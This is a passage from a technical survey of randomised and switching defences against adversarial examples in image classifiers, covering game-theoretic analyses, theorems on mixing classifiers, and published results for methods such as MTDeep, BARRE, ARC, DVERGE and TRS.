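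Randomness can also deter an attacker who loses something with each failure. Suppose the attacker gains 5 from each success and loses 1 with each failure. A try against the random classifier is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 on average, so a rational attacker never starts. A first try against the deterministic classifier has the same expected loss, but an attacker who succeeds can reuse the image without risk. With twenty further uses, the attack is worth 0.1 × 21 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.6 on average.

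This deterrent works only if the defender can notice failed attempts and penalise them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that a defender could respond well even to the crashes caused by wrong address guesses. If the server shut down in response to crashes, anyone could take it offline at will. If an alarm goes off at ten crashes a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and still break the 16-bit secret in about two and a half days on average. A failed adversarial example gives even less warning, because the classifier just returns the correct label.

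In *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014) measured a case in which the attacker had to keep continuous control for a set time. Their application moved at random among up to five operating systems, staying 40 to 60 seconds on each and never choosing the same one twice in a row. The attacker had exploits for three of the five. With all five in use, the chance that a given system is vulnerable is 3/5. The chance that it and the next are both vulnerable is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%, and each further move halves the chance that every system in the sequence is vulnerable.

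Across 300 fifteen-minute trials of each setup, using more systems reduced the attacker's success when the attacker needed control for more than 120 seconds, but increased it when the attacker needed control for between 60 and 120 seconds. An attacker who needs control only briefly benefits from a larger selection because any vulnerable system will do, while one who needs it for longer must find every system in a sequence vulnerable. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, also found from a mathematical model that some settings make the protected system less secure.

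Okhravi and colleagues got a much larger improvement by restoring each idle system to a clean state before using it again. The attacker then never kept control for more than 60 seconds, even when repeating the exploit every 20 seconds on average. Without this cleaning, switching systems at random only delays an attacker who needs one long, unbroken period of control, because enough vulnerable systems will eventually be used in a row.

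Black-box query attacks on classifiers also need many consistent answers. *PuriDefense* (2024) compares defences that clean up an image before classifying it, using attacks of up to 2,500 queries on CIFAR-10. Under a strong query attack, a classifier with one fixed cleaning method had lower robust accuracy than an undefended one, while a randomised method resisted several types of query attack. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against such attacks, but their objection concerns attackers who already have a promising image and only need to resubmit it.

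### Renewing before the attacker has finished

Evans and colleagues divide an attack into probing the system, constructing the exploit and launching it. Renewal can defeat the attack only if it comes before the launch has done its damage. If these steps take a total time A, and the time R between renewals is longer, an attacker who starts at a random moment finishes before the next renewal with probability 1 − A/R, and one who starts just after a renewal always does.

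For example, suppose an attack takes six hours and the defender renews the system once a day. The attacker can use the results for up to 18 hours a day. Renewing every 12 hours reduces this to 12 hours a day, and renewing every five hours stops the attack. Renewal can therefore limit the damage even when it is too slow to prevent an attack. Shacham and colleagues make a similar point about memory layouts that leak, although they found that renewal helps little against guessing.

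The calculation assumes that the attack has a minimum duration, but guessing has none. Renewing the layout every minute would not stop the Apache attack, even though that attack took 216 seconds on average. A full search at that speed lasts about 432 seconds, so the attacker has a 60/432, or 14%, chance of finding the secret in any given minute. Renewal again only doubles the average time to success, to about seven minutes.

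Automation also shortens the time an attack takes. Evans and colleagues note that once a program has leaked its secret, software can build the exploit immediately, so the only remaining delay is the time messages take to travel between attacker and server. The defence would have to renew the secret within that delay, which would take more resources than most services can spare.

For a classifier, A includes only the work the attacker has to repeat after each renewal. If this work consists of queries, it makes sense to count queries instead of hours, as Morphence does with its query budget. But if adversarial examples prepared on private copies transfer to each new model, A is just the time it takes to send one, and renewing the models more often will not help.

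## Can a randomly chosen classifier be more robust than any fixed one?

Suppose an attacker gets only one try at a classifier that the defender draws at random from a pool. As before, the attacker knows the pool and the probabilities but not the result of the draw. This is a zero-sum game, because each error is a gain for the attacker and an equal loss for the defender. The attacker chooses the perturbation most likely to cause an error, and the defender chooses the probabilities that make even the best attack as unlikely as possible to work. The score is the expected fooling rate,

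R = average over inputs (x, y) of max over δ of P(the drawn classifier mislabels x + δ).

R is the adversarial risk, and 1 − R is the robust accuracy. Randomness helps the defender only because the attacker must choose δ before the draw. R averages over draws, so it leaves out the extra successes of an attacker who can resubmit the same image.

### Two classifiers and a coin

Suppose an attacker can fool classifier A with one perturbation of an image and classifier B with another, but no single perturbation fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attack always succeeds. If the defender instead tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the attacker has to guess which one will be used and succeeds half the time. Choosing at random doesn't help if a single perturbation fools both classifiers.

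*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) extended this reasoning to a whole dataset. With two classifiers, every image falls into one of five groups. The last two columns give invented examples with 100 images each.

| What the attacker can do | Error of A alone | Error of B alone | Error of even mix | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
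| Fool either, but not both at once | 100% | 100% | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25 | 40 |
| Fool only A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Fool only B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Fool neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40 | 40 |

In both examples, A alone has a fooling rate of 50% and B alone 55%. The even mix lowers the rate to 42.5% in the first example, but leaves it at 50% in the second. The only difference between the examples is that 15 images have moved from the first row to the second because more attacks transfer between the classifiers.

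Let p be the share of images in the first row. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that mixing beats the better classifier exactly when p > |R_A − R_B|. The even mix is then the best one, with

R = ½ (R_A + R_B − p).

Otherwise the defender should use the better classifier alone. An uneven mix, such as 90% to 10%, is never the only best choice. They add that a large p is hard to achieve in practice because adversarial examples transfer.

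### A theorem in favour of mixing

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, had earlier made a more general case for random classifiers. They assumed two labels, either of which can occur with any input, and an attacker who does not randomise. The attacker's score is the fooling rate minus λ times the share of inputs altered, where λ is between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, no fixed classifier and fixed attack can each be the best reply to the other. Once the attacker has pushed inputs across the decision boundary, the defender does better by changing the labels it assigns near the boundary, and a different attack then becomes best. The paper also proves a similar result for a penalty that grows with the size of the change to each input.

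Their main theorem concerns a mixture of any fixed classifier h₁ and a second classifier h₂, which is the best classifier against the attacker's best attack on h₁. If the defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise, the attacker's best score is strictly lower than against h₁ alone, for every α between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1.

The mixture works because attacks on h₁ tend to fail when h₂ is chosen. Adding h₂ also creates new attacks, but these succeed only with probability 1 − α. That is less than λ, so the penalty for each one exceeds the attacker's expected gain. Without a penalty (λ = 0), no value of α is allowed and the theorem gives no guarantee. Standard robustness tests, including the one Pinot and colleagues ran, do not penalise the attacker.

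For that test, they trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, then trained a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. The mixture used the first classifier 80% of the time and the second otherwise. They attacked it with projected gradient descent on the weighted average of the two classifiers' losses, an adaptive attack that took account of the random draw. With ε = 8, the mixture's robust accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower, 0.80 instead of 0.83. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.40.

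### A stronger attack reverses the result

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that averaging the losses can make an attack miss weaknesses that each classifier has. Suppose an image sits at the origin of a plane and an attacker can move it a distance of 1 in any direction. Classifier A errs if the image moves at least 0.9 to the right, and B errs if it moves at least 0.9 upwards. Moving the image the full distance in either of these directions fools one classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time if the defence chooses A or B with equal probability. But the averaged gradient points diagonally, so following it moves the image only about 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards. Neither classifier errs, and the defence looks perfect. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, leaving the attack with no direction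 in which to move the image.

For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the averaged attack is equivalent to attacking an imaginary classifier that may not be in the pool at all. Their own attack, called ARC, works through the real classifiers instead, starting with the most probable:

1. Estimate where the current classifier's nearest decision boundary lies.
2. Adjust the perturbation to cross that boundary, while staying within the limit.
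3. Keep the adjustment if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise, then go on to the next classifier.

On neural networks, ARC repeats this loop in small steps. For linear classifiers with two labels, if every classifier labels the original input correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that lowers the mixture's accuracy when one exists.

They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence and attacked it both ways. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8, except on ImageNet, where ε = 4. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

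| Dataset | Adversarial training alone | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Measured with ARC, the mixture was less robust than its first classifier on all four datasets and with all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10. The best policy was to use the adversarially trained classifier every time. Running the averaged attack from ten random starting points did not reveal this weakness. It instead raised the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62.95%, because a perturbation with a higher average loss may fool fewer classifiers.

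Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts about the original result. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag note that an attacker can fool the second classifier on every image. In the original test, the first was fooled on 58% of images. Even if no perturbation fooled both, the attacker could target the first classifier on those images and succeed 80% of the time, then target the second on the rest and succeed 20% of the time. That gives a fooling rate of 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.42, or about 55%, so robust accuracy could not have exceeded about 45%, ten points below the reported 55%.

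The 2022 paper also tested three models trained with DVERGE, a method designed to give models different weaknesses. Each model classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but a direct attack could fool it completely. If no perturbation fooled two models at once, an equal mix would have a robust accuracy of about two thirds. Its measured robust accuracy was 43.36% under the averaged attack and 14.88% under ARC. To reduce accuracy to 14.88%, ARC must have fooled all three models with the same perturbation on at least 55% of the images. The models therefore shared weaknesses that attacks on a single model rarely found.

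ARC does not always find the most damaging perturbation either, so the true figures may be lower still. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already noted that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proved that finding the best attack is in general NP-hard, even for linear classifiers with two labels, if the number of classifiers grows with the number of input features. This hardness helps a defender only if attackers have no good approximate method, and ARC is a fairly good one.

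### How much a mixture can gain

For a pool of M classifiers, listed from the lowest fooling rate R₁ to the highest R_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper gives limits that hold whatever the probabilities:

min over k of (R_k / k) ≤ R ≤ R_M.

No tighter limits are possible if only the individual fooling rates are known. The upper limit means that a mixture is never less robust than its worst member. Fixed ensembles, which average the scores of several models before choosing a label, have no such guarantee. The lower limit applies when the weaknesses are as separate as possible. A mixture of five classifiers that each have a fooling rate of 58% could at best have a rate of 58/5, or 11.6%. For two classifiers, mixing can't help if one has more than twice the fooling rate of the other.

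Real mixtures are far from the lower limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a training method, BARRE, that starts with one adversarially trained classifier and trains each later one on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture so far. On CIFAR-10, with the small network ResNet-20 and the ARC attack, a single classifier had a robust accuracy of 41.99%. A random choice among five classifiers that had been adversarially trained separately reached 45.77%, and a random choice among five trained with BARRE reached 47.35%. If all five BARRE classifiers had been as robust as the first, with completely separate weaknesses, the mixture would have reached about 88%.

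A fixed ensemble does about as well as BARRE. With four ResNet-20 classifiers, the fixed method MRBoost reached 46.34% and BARRE reached 46.44%. With four of the larger ResNet-18, MRBoost reached 52.15% and BARRE 52.13%. BARRE is faster because it runs one classifier per image, while MRBoost runs all four. But an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image to the fixed ensemble.

### When a fixed classifier does as well

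*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that with two labels, 0 and 1, for any random classifier there is a fixed one that is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers 1. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier that answers 1 if h(x) > t and 0 otherwise. Picking t uniformly at random reproduces the random classifier, because t falls below h(x) with probability h(x).

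For an input whose true label is 0, the attacker's best perturbation raises h as far as possible, say to 0.7. This fools the classifier at every threshold below 0.7, and no allowed perturbation can fool it at any other threshold. The same perturbation is therefore best against all thresholds, so knowing t wouldn't help the attacker. When the classifier is drawn at random from a finite pool, R therefore equals the average of the fixed classifiers' fooling rates, and at least one of those classifiers has a fooling rate no higher than R.

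For an even mix of two classifiers, this construction produces only two fixed classifiers. One answers 1 if either member does, and the other answers 1 only if both do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in a plane, where one point with label 1 has probability 1/2 and three points with label 0 have probability 1/6 each. No classifier with a straight boundary has a fooling rate below 1/3, but an even mix of two such classifiers achieves 1/4. The fooling rates of the "either" and "both" classifiers must average 1/4. A fixed classifier's rate is a multiple of 1/6 here, so one of the two has a rate of 1/6 or less and beats the mixture. But its boundary has a corner, so a defender limited to straight boundaries can't use it.

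Whether mixing helps therefore depends on which classifiers the defender may use. In the paper's most extreme example, the only input is a point with label 1, and the allowed classifiers have straight boundaries exactly ε away from it, one in every direction. The attacker can fool any of them by moving the point to its boundary, so each has a fooling rate of 100%. A classifier drawn uniformly from all directions has a rate of zero, because each perturbation fools only one of infinitely many. But a fixed classifier that always answers 1 would also have a rate of zero, so the defender needs randomness only because the example doesn't allow that classifier.

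Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that mixing gains nothing if the allowed set already contains the "either" and "both" combinations of all its members. This is compatible with Pinot and colleagues' theorem that mixing helps, because they subtract a penalty on the attacker from the score. They allow any classifier given by the sign of a continuous function g, and this set contains the combinations because max(g₁, g₂) and min(g₁, g₂) are continuous too. Mixing therefore cannot lower the plain fooling rate below what fixed classifiers in their set can achieve. Mixing may still help in experiments, where the allowed set is much smaller. Two networks of a given design may be more robust as a random mixture than any single network of that design, although a larger network that combines both could match them.

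As in the spam filter of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker's costs matter in strategic classification, where people change their own data to get a better decision, for example on a loan. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) compared fixed decision trees with even mixtures of two trees on three datasets. People knew the mixture but not which tree would classify them. The mixtures beat the best fixed tree when changing the data had an intermediate cost.

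### Drawing the randomness in advance

A classifier that adds random noise to each image is a mixture too, with one member for every noise pattern. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, derived a guarantee for such classifiers that does not depend on testing any particular attack. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the perturbation has an overall size of at most a, an attack can raise the error rate by at most

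2Φ(a / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise hides part of the difference between the original and the altered image, and no classifier can react to a difference that the noise has hidden. With a = σ = 0.5, the error rate can rise by at most 38 percentage points. Increasing σ strengthens the guarantee but makes ordinary images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, their networks had an accuracy of over 82% on unaltered images and a guaranteed robust accuracy of 45% for a = 0.5.

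With two labels, the threshold theorem implies that a fixed classifier can do at least as well, but using it would require the exact value of h(x), which is an average over infinitely many noise patterns. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) offer a practical approximation. The defender draws n random seeds once, runs the classifier with each seed on every input, and returns the majority answer. This procedure is itself a fixed classifier, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the seeds.

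As with randomised smoothing, a large enough vote is almost certainly right if the true label has a clear majority. Here the vote has to be right for every allowed perturbation of an image at once, so the required number of seeds depends on the number of allowed perturbations, |A|:

n = (100 / η²) · log(|A| / δ).

Here η is the margin by which the probability of an error must stay below one half, and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's fooling rate is at most δ plus the share of images on which the random classifier's worst-case error is at least ½ − η. That share is at most 2R / (1 − 2η). For R = 10% and η = 0.1, the bound on the vote's fooling rate is therefore 25% plus δ. The actual share is much closer to 10% if the random classifier's errors are concentrated on images it nearly always gets wrong.

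The guarantee is weakest where randomness helps most. In the first row of the two-classifier table, an even mix is wrong half the time, so there is no majority for a fixed vote to follow. In Example 1, the theorem would only limit the fixed vote's fooling rate to 60%, compared with 42.5% for the mixture. The number of seeds required is also impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and each can take up to 17 values when ε = 8. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million seeds.

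Far fewer networks were enough in an experiment by Ahmadi and colleagues, who tested a defence that replaces some of a network's filters with random ones. They compared a vote of 11 networks with fixed random filters against a vote of 30 runs of a network that draws new filters each time. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under projected gradient descent was 63.02% for the fixed version and 62.49% for the random one. This does not directly test the theorem, because they trained the 11 networks separately with their filters already in place. The attacks may also have been too weak. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, usually lowers accuracy further than projected gradient descent, but the fixed version's accuracy was higher under AutoAttack, at 66.96%.

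Another way to remove randomness is to draw one answer for each possible input and always return it. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) shows that this barely changes the error when an adversary has corrupted the training data, provided no single input is too common. The method would be a poor defence against adversarial examples, because an attacker could search near an image for an input whose stored answer is wrong.

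### More than two labels

With three or more labels, a random classifier can be more robust than every fixed one, even if the defender may use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely images, each from a different class. The images form a ring, and the attacker can make any two neighbours identical by altering both. A fixed classifier must give the shared image one label, so it fails on at least one of the neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five images, so its fooling rate is at least 3/5. A random classifier can label each shared image as either neighbour with equal probability. It is then right half the time on all five images, so its fooling rate is 1/2.

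Such a ring is impossible with two labels. Only images with different labels conflict, so the labels would have to alternate around the ring, which requires an even number of images. In an even ring, a fixed classifier can protect every second image, and protecting half the images is as good as the random classifier does.

The advantage of randomness can approach 1/2. Suppose there are ten images from ten classes, and the attacker can make any two of them identical but never three. A fixed classifier can protect only one image, so its fooling rate is 90%, while a random one can keep the rate at 50%. This arrangement is possible if the limit applies to the overall size of the perturbation, but not under the common limit of ε per pixel, because if every pair of images then has a shared altered version, all ten have one in common. The ring of five is possible under either limit.

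The 2025 paper also found that the best fooling rate is much easier to compute for a random classifier than for a fixed one. The random version is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, while the fixed version requires a search over combinations of images to protect. However, the best rate can be very sensitive to the data. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a three-class case in which it is 1/3 for every dataset in a sequence but 2/3 in the limit.

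All these examples need images of different classes that are very close together. With ε = 8, two images conflict only if no pixel differs by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255, and photographs of a frog and a lorry will rarely be that similar. If no images conflict, some fixed classifier has a fooling rate of zero, and randomness cannot improve on it. BARRE's gains on CIFAR-10 therefore probably reflect the limits of the networks people can currently train, and a better fixed network could eliminate those gains.

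## Does switching among several models protect them?

A defender who already has several trained networks for the same task can switch among them with little extra computation, because only one has to run for each input. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this defence to image classifiers by picking a network at random from a pool to classify each image. The protection depends on how often an attack on one network also fools the others, and on whether the attacker can target the whole pool at once.

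### Choosing the probabilities

MTDeep treats switching as a game with two types of user. Honest users submit ordinary images, while hostile users choose from a list of attacks. If α is the probability that a user is hostile, the defender chooses how often to use each network so as to maximise

α · (accuracy under the attacker's best attack) + (1 − α) · (accuracy on ordinary images).

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it. The defender commits to the probabilities of using each model. The attacker can learn these probabilities by watching the system for long enough, and picks the attack on the list that works best against them.

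Sengupta and colleagues trained three networks on MNIST: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). They used the fast gradient sign method to build one attack against each, with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and tried every attack on every network. The table gives the fooling rates, with the last two rows calculated from the first three.

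| Defence | Attack built for CNN | Attack built for MLP | Attack built for HRNN | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% | 88.4% |
| MLP alone | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% | 98.0% |
| HRNN alone | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Uniform switching | 72.1% | 75.5% | 59.2% | 75.5% |
| MTDeep's probabilities | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

When every user is hostile, MTDeep uses the CNN with probability 0.274, the MLP with 0.061 and the HRNN with 0.665. The attack built for the CNN then succeeds with probability 0.274 × 88.37% + 0.061 × 63.63% + 0.665 × 64.28%, or about 71%. The other two attacks do equally well, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. Most of the improvement over the CNN alone comes from switching itself, and choosing the probabilities carefully adds about five percentage points.

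Honest users lose little accuracy, since the mix classifies 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the CNN. When the HRNN classifies an image instead of the CNN, expected accuracy rises by 24.1 points if the image carries the attack built for the CNN and falls by 0.4 points if it is ordinary. If α is the fraction of users who are hostile, switching therefore raises overall expected accuracy when 24.1α > 0.4(1 − α), or when α is above about 1.6%.

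For ImageNet, the pool contained six well-known networks. The attacks were universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a particular network on most of the images it is added to. When every user was hostile, MTDeep was 42% accurate. The best single network, VGG-19, was 22% accurate in its worst case, three others were between 16% and 22% in theirs, and the remaining two were below 7%. Uniform switching would have reached about 35%, calculated from the same matrix. The mix lost more accuracy on ordinary images here, labelling 91.7% of them correctly, against 95.5% for the best network.

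In the chosen mix, a network's own weakness matters less than how much it differs from the others. CaffeNet gets a probability of 17%, although the attack built for it fools it 93% of the time, because it resists the attacks on the two VGG networks better than most of the pool. VGG-16 is less vulnerable but gets a probability of zero. It is nearly a duplicate of VGG-19, and the attack built for VGG-16 fools VGG-19 on 73.5% of images.

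### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues call a pool differentially immune if each attack works well on one network and badly on the rest. With e(n, u) as the fooling rate, in per cent, of attack u on network n, they define

δ = min over u of [max over n of e(n, u) − min over n of e(n, u) + 1] / [max over n of e(n, u) + 1].

For each attack, the fraction compares the network it hurts most with the one it hurts least, and δ is the smallest of these fractions. It is 1 if every attack always fools one network and never fools some other, and 1/101, or about 0.01, if every attack always fools all of them. On MNIST, the attack built for the CNN gives the smallest fraction, so δ = (88.37 − 63.63 + 1) / 89.37, or 0.29. For the ImageNet pool, Sengupta and colleagues report 0.34, but applying their formula to their published matrix gives about 0.40.

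A high δ does not guarantee that switching helps. Suppose every attack fools network A 10% of the time and network B 90% of the time. Then δ = 81/91, or 0.89, but the defender should use A every time. δ reflects how much the networks differ, but switching helps only if each network is strong where another is weak.

Using different network designs gave little immunity on MNIST, where the attack built for the MLP fooled the HRNN on 76% of images. Sengupta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training networks on separate parts of the data did not stop attacks from transferring between them. They left how to build differentially immune networks as an open problem.

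### When switching is worse than the best member

Sengupta and colleagues then adversarially trained the three MNIST networks and added a stronger attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work. This attack fooled the CNN on 20% of images, the MLP on 10% and the HRNN on 40%. Uniform switching had an error rate of about 24%, worse than the 20% worst case for the CNN alone. They attribute the 24% to MTDeep, but the matrix shows that it belongs to uniform switching. Using the CNN about 60% of the time and the MLP about 40% would reduce the worst case to roughly 16%, because the attack that most harms the MLP barely affects the CNN.

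Both comparisons are uncertain because Sengupta and colleagues tried the stronger attack on only 20 images. Each image accounts for five percentage points, so the gap between uniform switching and the CNN is less than one image. Regardless of sample size, a defender who chooses every network with equal probability sends the weakest ones as many inputs, on average, as the strongest.

### Attacks on the whole pool

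Each attack on MTDeep's list was built for one network rather than optimised against the whole pool, although MTDeep assumes the attacker knows every network in it. The game guarantees the best probabilities only against the listed attacks, and an attacker who knows the pool has no reason to use only those.

Even within the list, the attacker in the game is weaker than it could be, because it must use the same attack on every image. Suppose one attack fools the whole pool on half the images and a second fools it on the other half. Either attack alone has a fooling rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image has a rate of 100%. Choosing the best attack for each image never lowers the overall fooling rate, so the 71% on MNIST and 58% on ImageNet are lower limits on what such an attacker could achieve.

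An attacker can also compute one perturbation for several networks together. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* describes two properties of perturbations that transfer well. The loss changes little around them, so small differences between models do not undo the attack, and the perturbations lie close to a local optimum for every model used to make them. The paper proposes an attack that searches for perturbations with both properties. ARC attacks the defender's actual mixture, working through the models in the pool one at a time.

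Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC on a pool whose members were all fairly robust. They trained up to eight ResNet-20 networks separately with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, starting each from different random weights. Each had a robust accuracy of about 62% under a limit on the overall size of the perturbation. Switching among all eight with equal probability raised robust accuracy by less than three percentage points. A defender who can train and store eight networks would probably gain more robustness from one larger network.

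### How long a pool lasts

Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, measured how long a pool holds out rather than how often one attack fools it. Their software runs attacker and defender as opponents in a turn-based game. They used it for a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 with the following rounds:

1. The attacker submits the current version of an image that every model in the pool originally classified correctly.
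2. The defender draws a model at random and answers with it.
3. If the answer is wrong, the attacker wins. Otherwise the attacker receives that model's gradient and takes one step of projected gradient descent.
4. The game ends in the defender's favour after 20 rounds.

Each step changed a pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, and the total change to any pixel was limited to 8 levels (ε = 8). Ahmed and colleagues ran 100 games for each pool, using three network designs, each with and without adversarial training.

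| Pool | Average rounds until the attacker won |
|---|---|
| One undefended model | 2.2–2.4 |
| Three undefended models | 4.6 |
| One undefended, one adversarially trained | 5.5–5.8 |
| One undefended, two adversarially trained | 6.8–6.9 |
| One adversarially trained model | 8.1–8.5 |
| Two adversarially trained models | 9.3–9.5 |
| Three adversarially trained models | 9.7 |

A pool of three adversarially trained models lasted about one round longer than the best single one, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Adding an undefended model to an adversarially trained one made the defence fail almost three rounds sooner, although diversity is supposed to strengthen it. The attacker needs only one wrong answer, and in a pool of two the weaker model answers half the queries, so the attacker soon reaches it.

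The averages are hard to interpret because they cover only successful attacks. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 82.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 51.6% under a ten-step attack with the same limit. About 62% of the images it gets right therefore remain correctly classified after ten steps, and many games on such images probably ended without a win for the attacker and were left out of the average. A pool that stopped more attacks entirely, but lost the remaining games just as fast, would look no better in the table. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attacker always succeeds in general, without giving success rates next to the averages.

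They attribute the attacker's progress to the similarity of the models' gradients. If two models' gradients point in nearly the same direction, a step computed on one also pushes the image towards being misclassified by the other, so random switching hardly disturbs the attack. They compared the gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.83 and 0.97 in every case, whether or not the models had adversarial training and whether the attacker or the defender won.

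The explanation is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it because each rests on a single image. According to the table, they also measure similarity between total perturbations rather than individual gradients. Two perturbations from the same round share every earlier step, so they would look similar even if the latest gradients did not. The fooling rates in MTDeep's matrix are more direct evidence of shared weaknesses, since they measure how often an attack on one network works on another.

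### Training models to have different weaknesses

If networks trained in the usual way share weaknesses, a defender can try a training method that gives them different weaknesses. Researchers designed most such methods for fixed ensembles, but a defender can also switch among the trained networks.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed ADP, which trains the models in an ensemble to make the same top prediction but distribute the remaining probability differently. Given a picture of a cat, all the models should predict "cat", but one might give its remaining probability to "dog" and another to "frog". A perturbation that pushes one model towards "dog" should then be less likely to push the others the same way.

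Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested the published ADP ensemble on CIFAR-10 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), with ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The reported robust accuracy was 48%. Making the attack's steps three times larger reduced it to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. They then used a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already mislabels and moves back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it reduced accuracy to 0%.

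The original attack used ten steps of ε/10 each, so a pixel could move by at most ε in total. A pixel whose random starting point was near one edge of the allowed range could not reach the other edge. ADP seemed robust mostly because the attack stopped early, and exposing this took no special knowledge of ensembles.

Tramèr and colleagues broke two more ensembles with ε = 0.031, about 8 brightness levels. One gave each class a binary code and trained each network to predict a different bit of it. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Its robust accuracy fell to 1.5%.

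*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) aims to keep the networks from sharing the same weaknesses. Neural networks rely partly on faint patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and adversarial examples exploit these patterns. DVERGE takes two training images, such as a cat and a ship, and alters the ship slightly until one of the inner layers of network A responds as it would to the cat. The altered image still looks like a ship, but it contains the patterns A uses to recognise cats. DVERGE then trains the other networks to label it "ship", so that they learn not to rely on A's patterns, and repeats this for every network in turn.

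In a DVERGE ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP. For GAL, an earlier method that trains networks to have gradients in different directions, the figure was over 80% between two of the three networks. By the standard of differential immunity, DVERGE had nearly solved the problem.

Although adversarial examples transferred poorly between members of the DVERGE pool, switching among them did not protect against ARC, which searches for perturbations that fool several members at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag also built switching pools from networks trained with ADP and with a later method, TRS. None of the individual networks was robust, and ARC again fooled the pools more often than the attack that averages the members' losses, by a wide margin for TRS.

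Yang and colleagues acknowledge that white-box robustness stays low, because DVERGE spreads weaknesses among the members instead of removing them. When they combined it with adversarial training, the ensemble was more accurate on ordinary images and resisted transfer attacks better than with adversarial training alone, but it was weaker against white-box attacks with large perturbations. They attribute this to each network's limited capacity, since making the networks differ leaves less capacity for robustness.

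Ahmed and colleagues suggested that pools might work if training made the gradients more diverse, and planned to test TRS and a similar method called GradDiv. Results in *TRS* (2021) suggest that diverse gradients are not enough. The TRS method also makes each network smoother, so its gradient changes less from one point to the next. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | One-step attack, ε = 0.02 | Stronger attack, ε = 0.01 | Stronger attack, ε = 0.02 |
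|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 13.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 39.1% | 13.0% |
| Diverse gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS (diverse and smooth) | 44.2% | 50.6% | 15.8% |

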